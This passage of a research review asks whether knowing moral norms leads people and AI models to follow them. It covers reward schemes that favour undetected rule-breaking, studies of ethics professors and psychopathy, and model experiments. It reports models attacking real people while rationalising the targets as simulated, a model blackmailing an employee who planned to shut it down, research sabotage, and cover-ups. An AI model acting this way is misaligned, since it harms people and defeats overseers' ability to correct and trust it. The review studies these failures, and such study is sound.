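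If this kind of training usually produced compliance, high accuracy in a model trained this way would be good evidence of compliance, because high-scoring non-compliers would be rare. Accuracy still wouldn't entail compliance, and the strength of the evidence would depend on what the training rewards.

*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* argues that rewards can favour the wrong policy. Training can respond only to what the model's checkers, whether people or programs, detect. If they miss some violations, a policy that complies only when a violation would be detected earns more than one that always complies. Suppose a model earns 8 points for finishing a task within the rules, 10 for breaking them undetected and 0 for getting caught, and the checkers would miss a violation in 10 of 100 training episodes. A model that always complies earns 800 points, while one that breaks the rules only in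 those 10 episodes earns 820.

| Policy | Points over 100 episodes |
|---|---|
| Always comply | 800 |
| Always break the rules | 100 |
| Break the rules when a perfect forecast shows nobody will notice | 820 |
| Do the same with a forecast that is right 95% of the time | 783 |

In this example, which uses invented numbers, training would favour the policy that exploits gaps only if its forecasts were right more than about 97 per cent of the time. With less accurate forecasts, always complying would earn more reward. Better prediction could therefore make exploiting gaps more rewarding than complying.

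Developers also train models without rewards or penalties, using examples of good behaviour or documents that explain the norms. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* accepts that its argument about incentives doesn't apply to this training, but objects that these texts don't cover unnoticed conduct either. That objection seems too general, since a developer can write a story in which someone keeps a promise that nobody will ever check. Experiments would be needed to find out whether a model trained on such stories would behave the same way.

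The paper suggests that a real solution would enforce norms outside both the training rewards and anything the model can write. An example might be a payment system that rejects every transfer above a limit, which would keep the model within the limit however well it predicted verdicts. But a model that can't exceed the limit isn't complying with it, because it has no choice.

An agent with a good disposition may also break a rule long before it loses that disposition. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models an agent that learns how to behave by accumulating observations. Reversing a disposition formed from *n* observations takes about *n* contrary ones, but the median time to the first violation grows only as √(2*n* log 2). For 10,000 observations, the median is about 118 decisions. The paper proposes testing language models for the same pattern, using tasks that set a goal against a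 rule of conduct and vary the stakes on each side.

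## Evidence on knowing norms and following them

Experiments can help determine whether people and machines act on the norms they know. A good test records both what someone thinks of an act and what the same person does when faced with the choice.

### Ethics professors

Professional ethicists are a natural group to test because their job is to think about what people ought to do. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, surveyed 198 ethicists at universities in five US states, along with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments. The detailed figures below come from a 2011 draft of the study, *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*.

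The professors first rated acts on a nine-point scale from "very morally bad" to "very morally good", then answered questions about their own conduct. Schwitzgebel and Rust checked some of the answers against state voting records and the membership list of the American Philosophical Association. They also sent each professor up to three emails that appeared to come from students, and counted the replies. On topics they couldn't check, they asked one question that was easy to fudge, such as how often the person eats meat in a week, and one that was harder to fudge, such as whether last night's dinner included meat.

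| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think regularly eating the meat of mammals is bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Think regularly giving blood is good | 84% | 80% | 72% |
| Gave blood in 2008 or 2009, of those eligible | 13% | 14% | 10% |
| Think it is bad not to be marked as an organ donor on one's driver's license | 60% | 56% | 42% |
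| Are marked as donors | 68% | 65% | 69% |
| Think it is bad not to answer student emails consistently | 83% | 83% | 85% |
| Average replies to the three emails | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

Ethicists held stricter views on several issues but behaved much like other professors. Out of seven kinds of good conduct, they averaged 4.4, compared with 4.3 for other philosophers and 4.5 for other professors. Ethicists expressed the strongest support for charity. Schwitzgebel and Rust offered half the sample a $10 donation to a charity of their choice for completing the survey, but 59 per cent of ethicists responded both with and without the offer.

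Ethicists didn't follow their own views more closely than the other groups did, either. Across all the issues, the correlation between how people rated an act and what they did was 0.20 for ethicists, 0.24 for other philosophers and 0.16 for other professors. A correlation of 0.2 means the ratings account for only about 4 per cent of the variation in conduct. The link varied a lot by issue. Ethicists who thought more highly of voting voted more often (a correlation of 0.36), but professors outside philosophy showed no such link. On charity, ethicists' donations matched their stated standards the least of the three groups.

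Professors' views about answering students' emails were almost unrelated to how often they replied. Those who thought it bad to leave students unanswered replied to 63 per cent of the messages, and the rest replied to 61 per cent. Some respondents later explained that they had taken "student" to mean a student whose name they recognised, so they may not have thought they were breaking the norm.

Schwitzgebel and Rust conclude that ethicists behaved no better than the comparison groups on any issue. This is a little too strong for meat-eating. Among ethicists, 27 per cent reported eating no mammal meat, compared with 13 per cent of professors outside philosophy. These reports seem credible, because only 2 of the 110 people who said they ate no mammal meat also reported meat at their last evening meal. The eight-point difference between the groups in eating meat at that meal could be chance,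 but in samples of this size it is also compatible with a real difference of up to about 18 points. Ethicists probably eat somewhat less meat than professors in other departments, but the difference in conduct is much smaller than the 41-point difference in opinion.

Much of the conduct was self-reported, and people tend to overstate how well they behave. Of 122 professors who said they answered every student email and who received all three messages, only 31 per cent replied to all of them. Such errors affect the absolute figures more than the comparison between groups, since ethicists gave suspicious answers about as often as other philosophers did. A harder problem is that the study can't show how the ethicists would have behaved if they had not studied ethics. If people with worse habits are drawn to the subject and it improves them, they could end up average. According to Schwitzgebel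 and Rust's *The Behavior of Ethicists*, the two of them had led every quantitative study published on the question up to then, so other researchers had yet to test the finding independently.

The study compares people's conduct with their own moral opinions and doesn't measure how well anyone predicts verdicts. One would expect people's own opinions to influence their conduct more than a forecast of what others will condemn. If even those opinions are such a weak guide to what people do, a good score for predicting other people's verdicts is unlikely to be a strong one.

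### Psychopathy

Psychopathy, a personality disorder marked by a lack of remorse and concern for others, seems to offer a more dramatic case. In 2010 Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser gave moral dilemmas to psychopathic offenders, other offenders and healthy people. All three groups showed the same pattern of judgments. For example, they thought it worse to harm someone through physical contact than at a distance, even when either act would do more good than harm.

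*Rational, emotional, or both?* cites this study for the explanation that psychopathic people can tell right from wrong but aren't motivated enough to act on it. They also seem to find moral conflicts less unpleasant than other people do. Some experiments with separate questions about judgment and choice fit this explanation. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) found that people with strong psychopathic traits differed from others only in their choices. Someone with these traits might agree with everyone else about whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save five, but be more willing to say they would do it.

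However, a choice in a dilemma is only an answer to a question, and the dilemmas aren't about the crimes that the offenders actually committed. An offender who gives the usual answer about a runaway trolley may never have been asked about the kind of act that put him in prison, such as frightening someone into handing over money.

*Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* makes a similar objection. Standard dilemmas test abstract principles, and a person may be able to answer them through verbal reasoning, without any feeling for the victim. The researchers therefore asked members of the general public separately about physical harm and emotional distress, and found that psychopathy does affect judgments about causing distress. Participants with high levels of psychopathy also reported threatening and bullying others more, and using force more often to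 get money or goods. On this view, their judgment and conduct are abnormal in the same area.

Other evidence counts against the idea that psychopathic people make normal moral judgments. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* describes an influential early study of psychiatric patients legally classified as having Psychopathic Disorder. The patients struggled to distinguish moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, from breaches of convention, such as talking out of turn. *Beyond Trolleyology* reviews studies that estimate how far a person's answers depend on consequences, on moral norms and on a general preference for doing nothing. In American and British samples, people high in psychopathy were less sensitive to norms in both their judgments and their decisions. The review describes this link as very robust, whereas the link with consequences appeared in some samples but not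 others.

"They know but don't care" is therefore only one reading of the evidence, and probably too simple. It is safer to conclude only that the pattern of verdicts on the dilemmas Cima and her colleagues used didn't distinguish psychopathic offenders from people with no such history. Anyone who relied on that test to predict conduct would have missed a large difference. Researchers still disagree about whether a better test of judgment would have found it.

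### What language models state and what they do

Researchers can ask a language model to judge an act and then put the same model in a situation where it can carry out that act. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) investigated an incident in which a model attacked people outside the test it was taking. In replays, the model often attacked even where it stated, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found similar results in models from other companies.

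The model frequently reasoned while acting, on invalid grounds, that its targets were only simulated. It may therefore have judged the matter differently when acting than when asked, much as a person might decide that a rule doesn't apply when following it would be inconvenient. Either way, its answer to the direct question was a poor guide to what it would do.

Tests with fictional dilemmas can show both how a model judges an action and whether it takes it. In one, an AI agent working for a company learns from emails that an employee plans to shut it down and is having an affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reproduces typical reasoning from a model that went on to threaten him. The model wrote that "using personal information as leverage could be considered blackmail", then argued that its assigned goal mattered more. Ignorance of a norm explained most of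 the failures in *NormGym*, but this model recognized that its action might be blackmail before taking it. It also called the matter an ethical gray area, so its judgment was not clear.

In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Anthropic's model Claude misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Changing the name doesn't change what the model knows about the norm against sabotage, so that knowledge can't explain the difference in conduct.

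### Teaching norms and the reasons for them

If knowing a norm isn't enough to make a model follow it, more or better teaching might still help. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tried several kinds of training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three fictional dilemmas, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

Researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI faces a dilemma much like those in the test and does nothing wrong. This had surprisingly little effect. They then generated new transcripts with extra instructions, telling the AI, for example, to think carefully about its role and to be open about uncertainty, and deleted those instructions before training. The AI behaved well in both sets of transcripts, but in the second set it was more likely to discuss its values and explain its decision.

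In a third kind of training, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. For example, a user might be able to reach a reasonable goal by getting around somebody's oversight, and the AI talks the problem through with them. Claude wrote these conversations and then rewrote its answers to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why.

| Training | Amount of text, in tokens | Misbehaviour in the test |
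|---|---|---|
| None of these | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Good conduct with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewriting | – | 19% |

The advice worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas, though it had a twenty-eighth as much text and never showed an AI having to choose how to act. This is good evidence that text about norms can change conduct, and stronger evidence than the experiment on models' beliefs about themselves provided. Kutasov and colleagues think such text works by teaching ethical reasoning as well as correct answers. They may be right, but the answers with more reasoning were also better in other ways, and the last row shows how much the results depended on the quality of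 the answers. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the reasoning from the effect of that quality.

A near-perfect score on the test dilemmas was weak evidence of good conduct elsewhere. Models trained on similar dilemmas did much better on the test, but showed no such improvement in a broader automated audit of their behaviour, where the model trained on advice did best. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had also trained on similar dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations.

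Anthropic also trained models on documents that describe the constitution and on stories in which an AI behaves well. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many portrayed awkward conversations with users. They included the AI's thinking so that a model could learn the reasons along with the behaviour. After training on a large collection of both, the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent. The improvement lasted through later training that used rewards.

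In these experiments, models that could recall more facts about the constitution also tended to blackmail less. This is the closest evidence here to a measured link between knowing norms and following them, but the models were trained on different amounts and kinds of text, which could have improved recall and conduct separately. Training with rewards, however, raised factual recall without raising scores on open-ended questions about values.

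Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they tested mostly small and medium-sized models and can't rule out that Claude would do serious harm in scenarios they didn't test. They don't think such training would stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encouraged cheating, the problem that *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* describes. Even after the training, a model asked for its own beliefs sometimes gave different answers from those it attributed to Claude.

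Lindsey (2026), who studies the inner workings of models at the same company, is more pessimistic. He writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentions recent cases in which Claude and other systems attacked real people's computers or tried to cover up things they weren't allowed to do. His account is compatible with that of Kutasov and colleagues, who found one kind of training that generalised well and one that barely did. Nobody fully understands why the two differed, so a developer can't assume that new training will generalise.

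### Delphi inside other programs

A designer can attach a moral predictor to an existing system instead of teaching that system norms. Delphi's developers tried this with stories. A version of the language model GPT-2 wrote several candidates for the next sentence, and the program kept the one that Delphi rated most positively. Three people then rated each of 100 short stories on matters such as care, fairness and loyalty, and on whether the characters ended up better or worse off. Jiang and colleagues report that the stories produced with Delphi were no worse written and scored 12.1 to 30.5 per cent higher on these ratings than those from the strongest alternatives, one of which chose sentences for their cheerful tone.

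The selector did not train GPT-2, which kept generating sentences that the selector rejected and that would otherwise have appeared in the stories. If every candidate had been cruel, the program would have printed the least cruel one. If the designer had set the program to keep the lowest score instead, it would have used the same predictions to pick the cruelest candidates.

Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, ran that last comparison on programs that act, using 25 text adventure games. In these games, the player reads a scene description and types commands such as "open window". The games often reward bad conduct. In *Zork*, for instance, a player scores points by breaking into a house and can then steal what is inside.

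Their agent, called GALAD, has two parts. One is a small language model that proposes commands, and the other picks the command that it expects to earn the most points in the long run. Delphi was too large to consult at every step, so the researchers used it only to train the first part. They took transcripts of people and programs playing other games, had Delphi judge each command in its context, and weighted each example by

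1 − P(bad)

where P(bad) is the probability Delphi gave to the command being bad. A command with a P(bad) of 0.9 therefore counted one-tenth as much in training as one with a P(bad) of 0. By the time GALAD played, it seldom thought of the commands Delphi disliked, and Delphi itself was no longer involved.

The researchers compared several ways of using the moral scores. Harm is the average score for bad acts, and progress is the share of available points the agent earned.

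| How the agent uses moral scores | Harm | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (an earlier agent, trained on fewer transcripts) | 2.35 | 3.48% |
| To propose fewer condemned commands (GALAD) | 1.26 | 3.76% |
| The same, and to steer its choices during training in the game | 1.33 | 3.54% |
| The same as GALAD, and to deduct points for condemned acts | 1.53 | 2.45% |
| To propose more condemned commands (GALAD reversed) | 2.20 | 3.49% |

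Ammanabrolu and colleagues report that GALAD cut harmful behaviour by 25 per cent compared with the next best agent, and made 4 per cent more progress than its closest rival on progress. The 25 per cent figure measures harm relative to progress (0.33 against 0.44). Harm not adjusted for progress was 15 per cent lower (1.26 against 1.48). All the agents played poorly, earning less than 4 per cent of the points, so the experiment gives little evidence of how a skilled agent would behave.

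The reversed agent gives the clearest result. It used the same predictor as GALAD, with the same accuracy on the same transcripts, but did about 75 per cent more harm. Only the rule for using the score differed. Unlike its counterpart in the worked model, the reversed agent did slightly less harm than the agent without moral scores, perhaps because these games reward so much bad conduct that an agent pursuing only points will commit it anyway.

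The rule matters in less obvious ways too. Deducting points for bad conduct sounds like the natural method, but it left the agent with more harm and much less progress than GALAD, because the agent had to learn two conflicting aims at once. (The second model of morality used for deducting points and steering choices was a smaller version of Delphi, so part of the difference may come from weaker predictions.)

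The quality of the predictions does matter once the rule is good. When the researchers steered the agent with the games' own harm labels instead of a model's predictions, harm fell to 0.45 with hardly any loss of progress. Those labels are open to question, since crowdworkers who read 210 of the labelled scenes agreed with the recorded "good" or "bad" only 67 per cent of the time. An agent that avoided every act labelled harmful would be following the annotators' judgments, which other people might not share.
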